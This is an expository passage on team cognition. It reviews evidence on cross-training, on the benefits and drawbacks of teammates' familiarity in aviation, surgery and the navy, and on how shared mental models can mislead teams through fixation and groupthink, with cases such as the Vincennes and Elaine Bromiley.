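Shared mental models may not help team members back one another up. Sabella's doctoral research, *The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance*, compared being told about a teammate's job with watching it done, using 135 psychology students in teams of three. It appears to be the first of the two experiments that Marks and colleagues published. The teams' mental models did not predict how well members backed one another up. One possible reason is that neither kind of training gave students practice at the other job, so a student might have seen that a teammate needed help without being able to give it.

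### Why the pooled result is weaker

Salas, Nichols and Driskell (2007), in *Testing three team training strategies in intact teams*, pooled seven studies to find which parts of team training improve performance. They compared cross-training with two other strategies. The first, coordination and adaptation training, teaches a team to change how it coordinates and to manage with less communication, as in Entin and Serfaty's experiment with naval teams. In the second, guided self-correction, a team reviews its own performance and agrees on what to fix.

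Training as a whole had a small to moderate effect on performance. Coordination and adaptation training contributed most, while cross-training did not reliably improve performance. Salas co-authored both the 1996 and the 1998 experiments, so he had no obvious motive to understate the effect of cross-training.

However, seven studies are very few for separating the effects of three ingredients. Programmes that emphasized coordination may also have differed in their participants, tasks and trainers, and one unusual study could change the ranking. The analysis did not find a dependable benefit from cross-training, but this does not show that there is none.

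Cross-training also takes time away from practicing one's own job, which other training may not do. If three people have six hours to prepare and rotate evenly through all three positions, each gets two hours of practice in the position they will hold, instead of six. What they learn about their teammates has to help the team more than the other four hours of practice would have. An experiment doesn't measure this tradeoff if it gives both groups the same practice in their own roles and then adds cross-training for one group.

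In *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* (2000), Cooke, Cannon-Bowers and colleagues designed a shorter, "conceptual" form of cross-training that concentrated on knowledge of teamwork. They compared it with full cross-training and two control conditions in three-person teams flying simulated helicopter missions, and found weak support for the full version and minimal support for the short one. A team that can't spare the time for full cross-training may therefore gain little from an abridged course.

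Because laboratory tasks are simple, experiments could understate or overstate the benefits of cross-training. If a student can work out a teammate's job by watching for ten minutes, cross-training adds little to what untrained teams learn on their own. But simple jobs are also quick to teach, so an hour spent doing a teammate's job may teach a student most of it, whereas an hour would not teach someone most of a surgeon's job.

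Another explanation is that cross-training teaches people about their teammates' jobs without giving them direct practice at coordinating. A radar operator may know what information the commander needs and still fail to pass it on. Coordination training has people practise speaking up. This explanation would also fit the drone experiment, in which practice with disruptions usually prepared teams better than cross-training did.

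People can also learn to work together without studying a particular teammate's job. Ellis, Bell and colleagues (2005), in *An Evaluation of Generic Teamwork Skills Training with Action Teams*, taught general teamwork skills to people who then worked in four-person teams on a command-and-control simulator. Across 65 teams, the trained teams were better at planning and coordinating tasks, solving problems together and communicating. People can take general skills to a new team, whereas knowing one dispatcher's job is of little use to a paramedic who now works with the fire service.

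### Trained professionals

Some of the evidence from outside student laboratories is less helpful than it seems. *Coordinating Mechanisms Are More Important Than Team Processes*, a study of emergency dispatchers and paramedics, recommends cross-training for such teams, citing research in which cross-trained teams of naval cadets performed significantly better after only one session. But *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research on teams under stress, describes a study of naval cadets in which all the teams had cross-training and the teams differed in how well their members already knew one another. If this is the same study, it cannot show whether cross-training works, because no team went without it.

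The review found two other studies of cross-training, both with positive results. In one, the training made members' mental models more accurate. In the other, cross-trained teams had a better emotional experience than teams trained another way, which might make people more willing to attend but is little evidence of how they would perform. According to *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams*, cross-training has also made air traffic control teams more effective and efficient by helping controllers understand when and how to back up a colleague.

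### How cross-training compares with team training in general

Broader meta-analyses are more encouraging about team training than the one by Salas and colleagues, but they provide little evidence about cross-training. McEwan and colleagues collected 50 performance results and found an average effect of 0.58 after removing outliers. Only two of the 50 come from the 1996 and 1998 experiments, with one effect above that average and the other below it.

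Their results suggest that practice changes how people work together more than lectures do, though by an uncertain margin. Lectures had an effect of 0.19 on teamwork, which could easily be due to chance, compared with 0.50 for workshops, 0.64 for reviews of the team's own work, and 0.78 for simulations. The differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. They were smaller for performance, where lectures had an effect of 0.41 and simulations 0.57.

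Delise, Gorman and colleagues (2010), in *The Effects of Team Training on Team Outcomes*, pooled 23 published studies and found larger effects.

| Outcome | Average effect of team training |
|---|---|
| What members know | 1.37 |
| Performance, as judged by people | 0.88 |
| Feelings about the team | 0.80 |
| Performance, measured objectively | 0.76 |
| Teamwork skills | 0.64 |

The figure for knowledge comes from only four studies, at least two of which are cross-training experiments already described here. The differences between the outcomes were not statistically significant, but their order is consistent with training changing what people know more easily than what they achieve. The benefit also varied so much between studies that it may have been close to zero in some settings. Longer programmes did no better than shorter ones, which is somewhat reassuring for teams with little time,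 although the comparison covers all kinds of training.

The two reviews conflict on whether established teams gain as much as new ones. McEwan and colleagues found that training improved performance more in established teams (0.99) than in new ones (0.54), but they had only six results for established teams. Delise and colleagues found that new teams gained more on average (0.92, against 0.62 for established teams), but chance could explain the gap. It is therefore unclear how far results from students who have just met apply to people who have worked together for years.

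### Jobs that take years to learn

Rotation works best where members could do one another's jobs. Both pilots of an airliner can fly it, and they commonly swap flying and monitoring from one flight to the next. Without special training, each pilot regularly learns what it is like to depend on the other.

A surgeon and a nurse can't swap jobs to learn each other's work. Surgeons usually train for more than ten years, counting medical school, and no hospital would let a nurse operate for the experience. *Simulation-based education for building clinical teams* suggests that people can practise a colleague's role in a realistic simulation, after lectures and after watching someone perform it. A nurse who plays the surgeon might discover how hard it is to follow a conversation while tying off a vessel, and later wait until the surgeon has finished the knot before asking a question. The nurse would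 not learn to judge whether the bleeding is dangerous, but that is the surgeon's job. Watching may be enough to teach the nurse most of what the surgeon will need and when.

Another compromise is to cross-train only the leader, who can then explain each specialist's work to the others, but team members' predictions about one another still depend on the leader having time to explain. UC San Diego's reading list includes a 2023 work by Bäker and colleagues on cross-training leaders in teams that combine several specialties.

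People can learn about jobs in another organization through a secondment, in which their employer lends them to that organization for a time. For example, an AI developer might lend an engineer to a government office. In a job exchange, each organization sends someone to the other. Similarly, US law since 1986 has generally required military officers to serve in a joint assignment, working with the other services, before they can become generals or admirals.

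None of the experiments described here tested a secondment, and their results are hard to apply to one because it differs from laboratory cross-training. A secondment lasts for months, so the person can see the host organization under pressure and learn things nobody would think to put in a briefing, such as which deadlines are real. The person also learns whom to ask about what, which is transactive memory as much as a shared mental model. But in the experiments the whole team took the training, whereas after a secondment only one person understands the other organization. Colleagues benefit only if they consult that person or hear what he or she learned, and they lose access to most of that knowledge if the person changes jobs.

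Secondments are also hard to evaluate. The people who volunteer may already get on well with the other organization, so good cooperation afterwards might have happened anyway. Where almost everyone has to go, as with senior US officers, there is no suitable comparison group. An organization with more applicants than places could choose among them at random, then test whether the teams that sent someone had become better at predicting what the host would need in an emergency. It would have to test the colleagues who stayed behind as well as the person who went.

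## Does it help to have worked together before?

Cross-training gives people a general idea of a teammate's job. Working together also teaches them how a particular colleague does it. "Team familiarity" means how much a team's members have worked together before. Familiar teams usually do better, and familiar surgical teams finish operations somewhat sooner. It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from shared mental models, because people who work together also get more practice and may come to trust one another.

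### Tired crews and rested crews

Some of the best-known evidence comes from a NASA experiment on fatigue. In *Crew factors in flight operations*, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues (1986) had 20 volunteer airline crews fly a realistic simulated flight with an unexpected mechanical fault that created a heavy workload. Half flew it two to three hours after finishing three days of busy short-haul work, and the other half flew it after at least three days off duty.

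The crews who came straight from work were significantly more tired, but they talked to one another more, and an expert observer rated their performance significantly better on several aspects of safety. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, the researchers' explanation was that most of the tired crews had just flown together for three days, while the rested pilots usually had not flown together recently. When the researchers reanalysed the data, whether a crew had recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which summarizes the experiment in *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994), adds that crews who had recently flown together made fewer serious errors.

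However, the experiment was not designed to test familiarity. Three days of flying had also kept each tired pilot in practice, which could explain the result. The researchers could have ruled this out by swapping captains between some of the tired crews before the simulated flight. With only 20 crews, a few unusually good captains could also have affected the result.

### Accidents on the first day

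The NTSB looked for the same effect in real accidents. It reviewed 37 events between 1978 and 1990 in which it had found that the crew's actions were a cause or contributing factor, including the crash of Air Florida Flight 90. The captain and first officer were on their first day together in 11 of the 15 cases with records on this (73 per cent), and on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 cases with records on that (44 per cent).

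These shares mean little by themselves. If airlines changed every crew each morning, all accidents would happen on a crew's first day together, even if familiarity made no difference to safety. We would need to compare them with the missing base rate, which is the share of all flights that newly paired crews fly.

The NTSB estimated base rates from four airlines' schedules for one month of 1993. If the average pair flies together ten times before separating, about one flight in ten is a first flight together. The same calculation gives the share of days that are a pair's first day together.

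| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with records | 44% | 73% |
| Major airline 1, all flights | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2, all flights | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline, all flights | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline, all flights | 7.1% | Not available |

Even at the small passenger airline's rates, the highest of the four, one would expect only about two of the 16 accidents to happen on a first flight, and four or five of the 15 on a first day. If those rates applied to all the accident flights, a crew's first flight together was between six and seven times as likely as a later one to end in such an accident, though the risk on any one flight was still tiny.

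The main weakness is the missing records. Investigators may have been more likely to note how long two pilots had flown together if the pilots had only just met. If none of the 22 accidents without records happened on a pair's first day together, the share of first-day accidents would fall from 73 to 30 per cent, about the same as the small passenger airline's base rate. The result for first flights is more secure, because the same assumption would reduce that share only to 19 per cent, still well above all four base rates.

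New pairs may also have been at greater risk for other reasons. Of the 31 flights with information on delays, 17 had left late or were behind schedule, and more than half of the first officers were in their first year in that job. When an airline calls in a junior pilot to cover a disrupted schedule, it creates an unfamiliar crew, but the pilot's inexperience or the rush could cause an error on its own. Checking how often crews were on their first flight together in accidents that were not their fault would help to separate these explanations.

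In 31 of the 37 accidents, a pilot failed to notice or challenge a colleague's error. Unfamiliarity could contribute to this, because a first officer who met the captain that morning may not know whether an odd decision is a mistake or a habit, and may hesitate to ask.

### Surgical teams

Surgery provides much larger samples, because hospitals often change who works with whom and keep records of every operation. Reagans, Argote and Brooks (2005), in *Individual Experience and Experience Working Together*, studied how long joint replacements took at a teaching hospital. They separated the experience of individual staff, of the hospital as a whole, and of team members working with one another. Each had its own effect on how quickly teams finished, so familiar teams were not faster merely because their members had done more operations.

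Patient Safety Solutions' *Surgical Teams the Consistency Score* (2022) describes an analysis of more than 18,000 joint replacements, which scored each team on how consistently its members worked together. For every ten percentage points higher a team scored, a hip replacement took 4.1 minutes less.

In *Estimating the effect of familiarity in surgical teams on procedure time*, Tuzcuoglu, Keceli and colleagues (2026) analysed 33,374 operations of many kinds at the University of Chicago. An increase of one standard deviation in familiarity between the surgeon and the scrub nurse, who works beside the surgeon in the sterile area, shortened an operation by 1.9 to 3.7 minutes. Familiarity between the surgeon and the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area, had a smaller effect. Familiarity between the two nurses had no detectable effect. This pattern would make sense if nurses save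 time mainly by learning what a particular surgeon wants.

Most earlier studies could not establish whether familiarity caused the difference, because managers don't assign nurses at random. Familiarity will look less useful than it is if managers send a surgeon's regular nurse to the hardest operations, which take longest, and more useful than it is if they give regular partners the simple cases. Tuzcuoglu and colleagues tried to solve this by setting out which factors they thought influenced which others, then adjusting for those that could bias their estimate. The estimate is therefore reliable only if those assumptions are right. They also excluded pairs who had worked together fewer than five times, so their result is weak evidence about complete strangers.

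*A Systematic Review of Operative Team Familiarity on Metrics of Efficiency* (2022) covers 15 studies of 24,340 operations. More familiar teams finished about half a standard deviation sooner on average, but the plausible range runs from almost no difference to a full standard deviation. Results for patients' health were much more mixed.

Studies of deaths and complications matter more than studies of operating time, because a shorter operation is not necessarily safer. In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2020) used US Medicare records for two heart procedures to measure how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who looked after the patient during the hospital stay. One standard deviation more shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 13 per cent. If 50 in every 1,000 patients would otherwise have died, that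 would save five to seven lives. Patients whose doctors had worked together more also used fewer medical resources, so extra treatment does not explain their better survival. Some of these doctors presumably saw the patient at different times, which suggests that familiarity can help people who don't work side by side.

The University of Toronto reports a Canadian study in which high-risk operations also had fewer complications when the surgeon and anaesthetist knew each other better (*Surgical teams with more experience working together associated with fewer patient complications*, Zou, 2025). *Operating room organization and surgical performance* (2024), a review, found five studies in which stable teams had fewer complications.

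Most of the benefit may come early. Stelzl and colleagues studied pairs of surgeons and assistants in 8,546 operations across 14 hospital departments. According to Sheng, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Comment on "The influence of familiarity between the surgeon and their assistant"*, complications fell markedly within a pair's first 15 operations together. Sheng and colleagues warn that unmeasured differences may explain part of this. For example, a surgeon may stop working with an assistant after a few bad operations, so the pairs who reach their fifteenth are those who got on well from the start.

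Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, followed heart surgeons who operated at more than one hospital during the same period. The more operations a surgeon had recently done at a hospital, the lower the death rate among the surgeon's patients there. Recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference. If practice had mainly improved the surgeon's own skill, it should have helped at every hospital.

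The surgeons may have been learning how to work with each hospital's staff, but they could also have been learning its equipment and procedures. The study is therefore better evidence that the benefit of experience is partly specific to the hospital than that familiar teammates are the reason. Hospitals may also send more patients to surgeons who get good results there, which would produce some of the same pattern.

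### Familiar teams in new situations

Operations are mostly planned, so these studies don't establish whether familiarity helps when something new happens. *Expert Teams* (Espevik, 2011) tested this more directly in three simulator studies with the Norwegian navy. The first involved 24 officers in four submarine attack teams. Knowledge of individual teammates predicted how well a team did, even after accounting for its members' operational skills. Familiar teams also talked less when the workload was high, and their members' heart rates suggested less strain.

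The other two studies involved 177 naval cadets. Familiar teams were quicker and more accurate, and hit more targets. In one study, where members worked in separate places, familiar teams also had a higher anticipation ratio, meaning they passed on more information for each request.

But when the situation was new, familiar teams talked more than unfamiliar ones, for instance to confirm what they had heard. The NASA crews who had just flown together also talked more during a flight with an unexpected fault. Both results fit the evidence that good teams coordinate more explicitly when conditions change. Perhaps people who know a colleague's usual assumptions notice sooner when one of those assumptions no longer holds. They may also find it easier to ask a question that could sound foolish.

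Espevik compared teams whose members knew one another with teams whose members did not. The spaceship experiment by Georganta and colleagues instead compared different kinds of shared experience, and earlier disruptions gave teams no advantage. In their second experiment, with the marketing posters, they found no advantage for teams whose earlier disruption had come from outside the team over teams that had temporarily lost a member. Having worked together at all may matter more than what happened during that time.

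### Do mental models explain the benefit?

Suppose two paramedics have shared an ambulance for a year. Each knows the order in which the other will examine a patient, which is part of a shared mental model. One knows to ask the other about doses for children, which is transactive memory. They trust each other enough for one to say "I think that's the wrong drug" without starting a quarrel. They have also carried so many stretchers together that they lift at the same moment out of habit.

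A study that only compares familiar with unfamiliar teams cannot show which of these matters. Changing the task is one way to find out. The habit of lifting together doesn't help a team treat a patient trapped in a car, but knowing that a colleague goes quiet when overloaded still does. Espevik found that the advantages of familiarity carried over to new tasks, and argues that shared mental models of teammates therefore differ from transactive memory.

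The result makes practice at one task a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out trust, which could also carry over. Espevik inferred from how familiar teams communicated that they had shared mental models, which is weaker evidence than comparing what the members know.

*Team member familiarity and team effectiveness in the operating room* (2024), a Dutch study, surveyed operating-room staff at two hospitals. Staff who knew their teammates better rated the team as more effective, partly because they believed its members shared a mental model. Trust in teammates also predicted higher ratings.

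The study is better evidence that people in familiar teams feel their team is effective than that shared knowledge makes teams effective. The questionnaire covered both the content of people's mental models and how similar they believed those models were, but the study reports only believed similarity as a link between familiarity and effectiveness. People who have worked together for years may feel that they think alike whether or not they do. The ratings also came from the staff themselves, and only 12 per cent of the variation in them was between operating rooms, while most was between individuals.

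The value of familiarity probably also depends on how much a task makes people depend on one another. In a talk published by the Flight Safety Foundation (1990), Foushee cites a study of professional sport in which players' individual skills predicted 90 per cent of a baseball team's effectiveness but only 35 per cent of a basketball team's. Basketball players constantly pass and move in response to one another, while much of baseball is a contest between one pitcher and one batter. Luck must account for some of the remaining 65 per cent in basketball, but there is still much more room than in baseball for teammates' knowledge of one another to matter.

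### When teams stay together for a long time

Familiarity can also have drawbacks. Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996), in *Crew resource management*, compared 17 US Air Force tanker crews on a simulated mission with an in-flight emergency. Nine were fixed crews, whose members the air force kept together indefinitely, and eight were formed crews, put together for a short time as airline crews are. The fixed crews made more minor errors, averaging 4.4 per mission compared with 2.6 for the formed crews. The two groups did not differ in major errors or in how well they worked together.

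Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members become too familiar. The NASA experiment does not contradict this, because it compared a few days of flying together with little or none, while the tanker study involved a much longer partnership. But the evidence for a decline is weak, because the tanker study was small and only one of its three kinds of measure showed a difference.

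Complacency may be one reason for such a decline. A pilot who has flown with the same careful colleague for two years may stop checking that colleague's work. Foushee distinguishes complacency, which he thinks may come from low motivation, from "mindlessness", in which people do something without thinking because they have repeated it so often. A pilot may answer "set" to a checklist item without looking at the switch, because that has always been the right answer before. Foushee was writing about overlearned procedures rather than long-standing teams, but a crew that has run the same checklist together hundreds of times seems especially likely to fall into this habit, whereas a newcomer might still look at the switch.

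Long-standing teams may also hear fewer new ideas. In 1982, the management researcher Ralph Katz published a study of 50 research and development teams. The longer a team's members had worked together, the less they communicated with people elsewhere in the organization and outside it, and this isolation harmed their technical performance. A fixed surgical team could have a similar problem if none of its members sees how another team does the same operation. Familiarity may also make people reluctant to disagree with colleagues they like, which can lead to groupthink.

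An organization can limit these drawbacks by changing one or two members at a time. The newcomer brings outside experience and has a reason to ask why the team does things as it does, while the others keep most of what they know about one another. But if Stelzl's surgeons and assistants are a guide, even a small change disrupts a team's work in the first weeks, so a quiet period is a better time for it than just before a difficult operation.

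## When does a shared understanding mislead a team?

Colleagues who think alike can also make the same mistake. Similar mental models let a team act quickly together, but whether it does the right thing depends on how accurate those models are. For example, if two lifeboat crews searching for a missing kayaker both misjudge where the tide has carried him in the same way, they may quickly agree to search the wrong area.

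| | Mostly accurate models | Mostly inaccurate models |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Both boats go straight to the right area and divide it up without discussion | Both boats go straight to the wrong area and search it thoroughly |
| Different | Each crew knows something true that the other doesn't, so they lose time talking but may work out where he is | The boats search different wrong places, but an argument over the radio may expose a mistake |

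When both crews are wrong in the same way, neither notices a problem. They work together smoothly, and each takes the other's agreement as a sign that it is right. But if both learned the tides from the same out-of-date chart, their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

Very accurate models cannot differ much. On the network scores described earlier, two people who each score 0.9 against an expert must score at least 0.8 with each other. In general, the minimum is twice their accuracy minus one. But if each scores 0.5, they may have nothing in common, because each may know a different half of the expert's links. The Singapore soldiers' average accuracy was only about 0.2, so all four combinations can occur in real teams.

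### Is agreement harmful when the team is wrong?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that accuracy and similarity predict performance about equally well on average, but accuracy was the better predictor in some studies that measured both in the same teams. In *Relationships among team ability composition, team mental models, and team performance* (2006), Edwards, Day and colleagues had 83 pairs learn a complex task over two weeks. Accuracy predicted performance better than similarity did, and it partly explained why more able pairs performed better, while similarity did not.

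*Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (Resick, Mitchelson and colleagues, 2010) studied 67 three-person teams in a simulated search. Teams with more accurate models achieved more of their goals. Teams whose members had more similar models did not, but they scored higher on viability (roughly, how well a team could keep working together). Agreement may therefore make a team pleasant to belong to without making it more successful. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005) found no simple relationship between shared models and either safety or efficiency in real airport control towers.

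These studies suggest that similarity is not enough, but they don't show that it does harm when accuracy is low. To test that, researchers check whether the effect of similarity changes with accuracy. In a 2005 laboratory study of 70 student teams, *Scaling the quality of teammates' mental models*, similar teamwork models helped only if they were good. Mathieu and colleagues compared each team with several experts who differed from one another, since there may be more than one good way to work together. Lim and Klein report that having a good model did not by itself predict performance in that study. Their own study of soldiers found no combined effect of similarity and accuracy.

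Resick and colleagues found a different pattern when they simulated an earthquake in a virtual city. Observers timed how soon each team realized that it now needed to build power plants and hospitals and clear damaged land. The published coefficients imply roughly these speeds, in standard deviations from the average. "More" and "less" mean one standard deviation above or below the average team.

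| | More accurate | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|
| More similar | 0.1 faster | 0.2 faster |
| Less similar | 0.8 faster | 1.1 slower |

Among the less accurate teams, those whose members agreed were quicker to do what the city needed than those whose members disagreed, but among the more accurate teams they were slower. The first result is the opposite of what one would expect if agreement locked teams into a mistake. Perhaps members who each understood a different part of the problem combined their knowledge into a better answer, while members who were both confused and divided could not decide on anything. But the teams rated the concepts only after two rounds of dealing with the earthquake, so their response may have shaped their mental models rather than the reverse.

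The most direct evidence of harm comes from *When shared cognition leads to closed minds* (Santos, Passos and Uitdewilligen, 2016), which followed 68 teams of students and company employees as they ran imaginary companies in a five-week competition. In the third week, each member rated how closely four statements about the timing of the work were related. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 12 past winners. A week later, members rated how much their team learned, for instance by discussing errors and exploring other points of view.

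Among teams with inaccurate models, those whose members had more similar models reported learning less. One standard deviation more similarity went with a score about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. Similarity made no significant difference to learning when the models were accurate. Santos and colleagues think that members who shared an inaccurate model had no disagreements to make them discuss their assumptions, and so saw no need to change them.

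That explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't show that closed minds hurt the teams' performance. A company's final share price was not significantly correlated with similarity, accuracy or learning. Learning was related to adaptation, and adaptation to the share price, but the measures of learning and adaptation both came from members' own ratings. The inaccurate teams were also not badly wrong. The average team's ratings were only about one point from the winners' on a seven-point scale.

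The studies give good reason to care about accuracy, but they conflict on whether a team that is wrong would do better if its members held different views. None of them tested a team whose shared belief was disastrously wrong. Evidence on such teams comes mostly from accidents.

### The Vincennes and Elaine Bromiley

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. A sailor reported picking up a military identification signal, and the crew came to believe the airliner was an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. About seven minutes after take-off, the ship fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on board.

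Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation compared the crew's reports with data recorded by the ship's computers. The airliner had been climbing the whole time and sending a civilian signal, but crew members had told the captain that it was descending and gathering speed, as an attacker might. The investigators suggested that the errors came partly from stress and "scenario fulfillment," in which people unconsciously make the evidence fit the story they expect.

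In a later explanation, the ship's equipment was more to blame. The computer system had changed the airliner's tracking number and given the old one to an American aircraft descending far away, so anyone who looked up the old number would have seen a real descent. Even so, a crew expecting an attack had little reason to question a report of a descent.

The crew did not agree completely. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge this. But the captain was also fighting the gunboats and had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and firing on it, and a single warning was not enough to change the plan.

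The second case is smaller but more familiar to doctors. On 29 March 2005, Elaine Bromiley, 37, went into a clinic in England for routine sinus surgery. The anaesthetist anaesthetised her but then could not get air into her lungs. A second anaesthetist and the surgeon came to help, and the three senior doctors kept trying to put a tube down her throat. Her oxygen level stayed dangerously low for about 20 minutes, and she died 13 days later.

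The guidelines for this emergency tell doctors to stop trying and make an opening in the front of the neck. Michael Harmer, a professor of anaesthesia who reviewed the case, found that some nurses had recognized how serious the emergency was. One brought the equipment for the opening and told the doctors it was ready. Another arranged a bed in intensive care, then cancelled it because the doctors seemed to think she was overreacting.

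A researcher who averaged similarity across everyone in that room might have found it quite low, because the doctors shared a mistaken plan while the nurses had a more accurate view of the danger. Agreement among the people who make the decisions seems to matter more than the average, especially if the others are reluctant to challenge them. The doctors were experienced, and their persistence would have looked sensible if the third or fourth attempt had worked.

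Accident reports can show how a shared mistake survives contrary evidence, but they cannot show how often sticking to a plan is a mistake. Investigators choose cases that ended badly, so the reports leave out crews that fixed on an early judgement and turned out to be right.

### How people become stuck on a diagnosis

Psychologists use the term "fixation" for the failure to revise a judgement when new evidence counts against it. In *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009) tried to explain fixation with a mathematical model. They based it on observations of 39 trainee anaesthetists, each treating a simulated patient whose breathing tube had become blocked.

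A blocked breathing tube makes it hard to push air into the patient, but so do narrowed airways. A trainee who suspects narrowed airways will give a drug to open them, then look for signs that it is working. The more plausible the diagnosis seems, the less weight the trainee gives to signs against it, which makes it seem even more plausible. Meanwhile, the trainee stops considering other explanations.

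Some trainees had the opposite problem, which the researchers call "vagabonding". They jumped from one diagnosis to another without carrying out enough of the treatment to test any of them. For example, a doctor who thinks of a blocked tube but drops the idea before passing a suction catheter down the tube won't find the blockage. The successful trainees took a diagnosis seriously enough to test it, then moved on if it failed the test.

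In the model, action and diagnosis depend on each other. Each treatment step produces new information, so acting quickly can reveal a mistake sooner. Some bias toward the current diagnosis is useful because it keeps people working on one idea long enough to learn whether it is right, but too much leads to fixation. A team trying to avoid fixation therefore shouldn't simply encourage as much doubt as possible, because it might end up vagabonding, which means moving between diagnoses without pursuing any of them long enough to test it.

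The model describes one person's thinking, and a team could do better or worse than that person. A colleague with another explanation can keep it under consideration while the leader tests the first one. But if everyone shares the leader's diagnosis, they will look for the same signs, and each person who reports one will make the others more confident in the diagnosis.

### Groupthink

People can also keep a mistaken plan because they want to agree. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis called this "groupthink" and argued that members of a close-knit group may value unanimity so much that they stop assessing their options realistically. The danger is greatest if the group is cut off from outsiders, has a leader who pushes a preferred solution, lacks a methodical way of making decisions, and is under stress with little hope of finding a better solution.

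Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, believe in the group's morality, explain away warnings and hold stereotyped views of their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, pressure anyone who disagrees, and assume silence means consent. Some act as "mindguards" and protect the leader from unwelcome information.

His best-known example is the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, when the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. Cuban forces defeated them within three days. President Kennedy's advisers had assumed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the mountains, but the mountains were about 80 miles away across swamps. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, who worked in the White House, opposed the invasion in private memos but said little in the main meetings. The president's brother told Schlesinger not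 to push his objections further.

Janis found similar patterns in the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and in the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He also described two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis, in which he thought the groups had debated more openly. But he chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, which makes it easy to find bad discussion behind bad results. Records that became available later also suggest other explanations. Kramer (1998), in *Revisiting the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam Decisions 25 Years Later*, argues that the presidents' concern for their own political standing mattered more than a wish for harmony among their advisers.

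Later tests support parts of the theory, but not its central claim that cohesive groups are especially vulnerable. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups proposed more solutions when their leaders invited other views than when their leaders pushed their own, but cohesion made no detectable difference. Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, rated historians' accounts of government decisions. Groupthink was associated with poor procedures and directive leadership, but neither cohesion nor outside threats reliably predicted it.

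*Group cohesiveness and quality of decision making* (Mullen, Anthony and colleagues, 1994) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups tended to make worse decisions when their cohesion came from members liking one another, and better ones when it came from commitment to the task. So a leader who wants good decisions doesn't need to stop colleagues from becoming close, but should probably let them speak before announcing a preference.

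Groupthink and fixation can look alike, since in both the team carries on with a bad plan. In groupthink, pressure to agree stops people from voicing doubts or even forming them. In fixation, people sincerely believe they are right and fail to notice or accept evidence that they are wrong. Both can happen at once, but the Vincennes case looks more like fixation, because the doubtful officer spoke up and the captain fired anyway. The doctors treating Elaine Bromiley also seem to have been fixated. The nurses did hold back, but probably because the doctors were senior, not to preserve a friendly consensus.

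Whether anybody on the team has a doubt affects which remedy will work. Making it easier to speak up helps if somebody does, but it does much less if everybody is sure.

### What helps a team notice its mistake?

A common suggestion is to appoint a "devil's advocate" to argue against the plan. In *Shared mental models and shared temporal cognitions*, Santos (2016) recommends this for teams that think too much alike, but does not test it. In *Group approaches for improving strategic decision making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested the technique on groups of business students. Groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that simply sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and readier to accept them, which matters if the same people have to carry them out.

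A sincere dissenter seems to help a group more than a devil's advocate does. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), people produced better and more original ideas when a group member sincerely held another view than when someone only played that role. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested 201 managers and other employees. Groups whose members all began with the same preference mostly chose to read further information that supported it. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

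People may discount objections from someone who was told to object. An appointed critic can also stop after a few token arguments, while a person who thinks the plan will fail has a reason to persist. A leader can't order sincere disagreement, but can choose members with different views and ask each to write down an opinion before the discussion starts. These experiments all involved discussions without urgent danger, whereas the crew of the Vincennes had no time for a debate.

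Outside observers look like a more promising remedy for fixation. David Woods studied 23 experienced nuclear power plant crews in 99 simulated emergencies. According to the psychologist James Reason in *Human Error* (1990), the crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out a plan, but none of their mistakes in diagnosing the state of the plant. Only people who came to the problem fresh discovered the diagnostic mistakes.

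The same thing happened in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators thought the reactor's cooling system held too much water, but water was escaping through a valve that had stuck open. More than two hours later, a supervisor who had just arrived suspected the valve and had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak but came too late to prevent severe damage to the reactor.

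An outsider must also be willing to challenge the team. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, was watching the same airliner and had judged it was not a threat. He later wrote that he was astonished when the Vincennes's crew announced they would fire, but at the time he did not press them to identify the aircraft again. A team could give an observer a clear duty to question the diagnosis, and keep that person out of the work so that they do not become absorbed in it too.

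A team can also decide beforehand what will make it stop and reconsider. Since 2015, British guidelines have told anaesthetists to make no more than three attempts to insert a breathing tube, plus one by a more experienced colleague, before changing their approach. With such a limit, a nurse can say "That was the third attempt" without having to win an argument about whether the plan is failing. The limit is a sensible response to cases like Elaine Bromiley's, though it rests more on expert judgement than on trials.

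Airlines have long used similar triggers. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height before landing, the crew are supposed to climb away and try again. But the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do so in only about 3 per cent of such approaches. Most of the other approaches end safely, so pilots get used to ignoring the rule. A trigger probably works better if a junior member has the authority to invoke it and the team has practised responding when someone does.

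## What changes when several organizations must act together?

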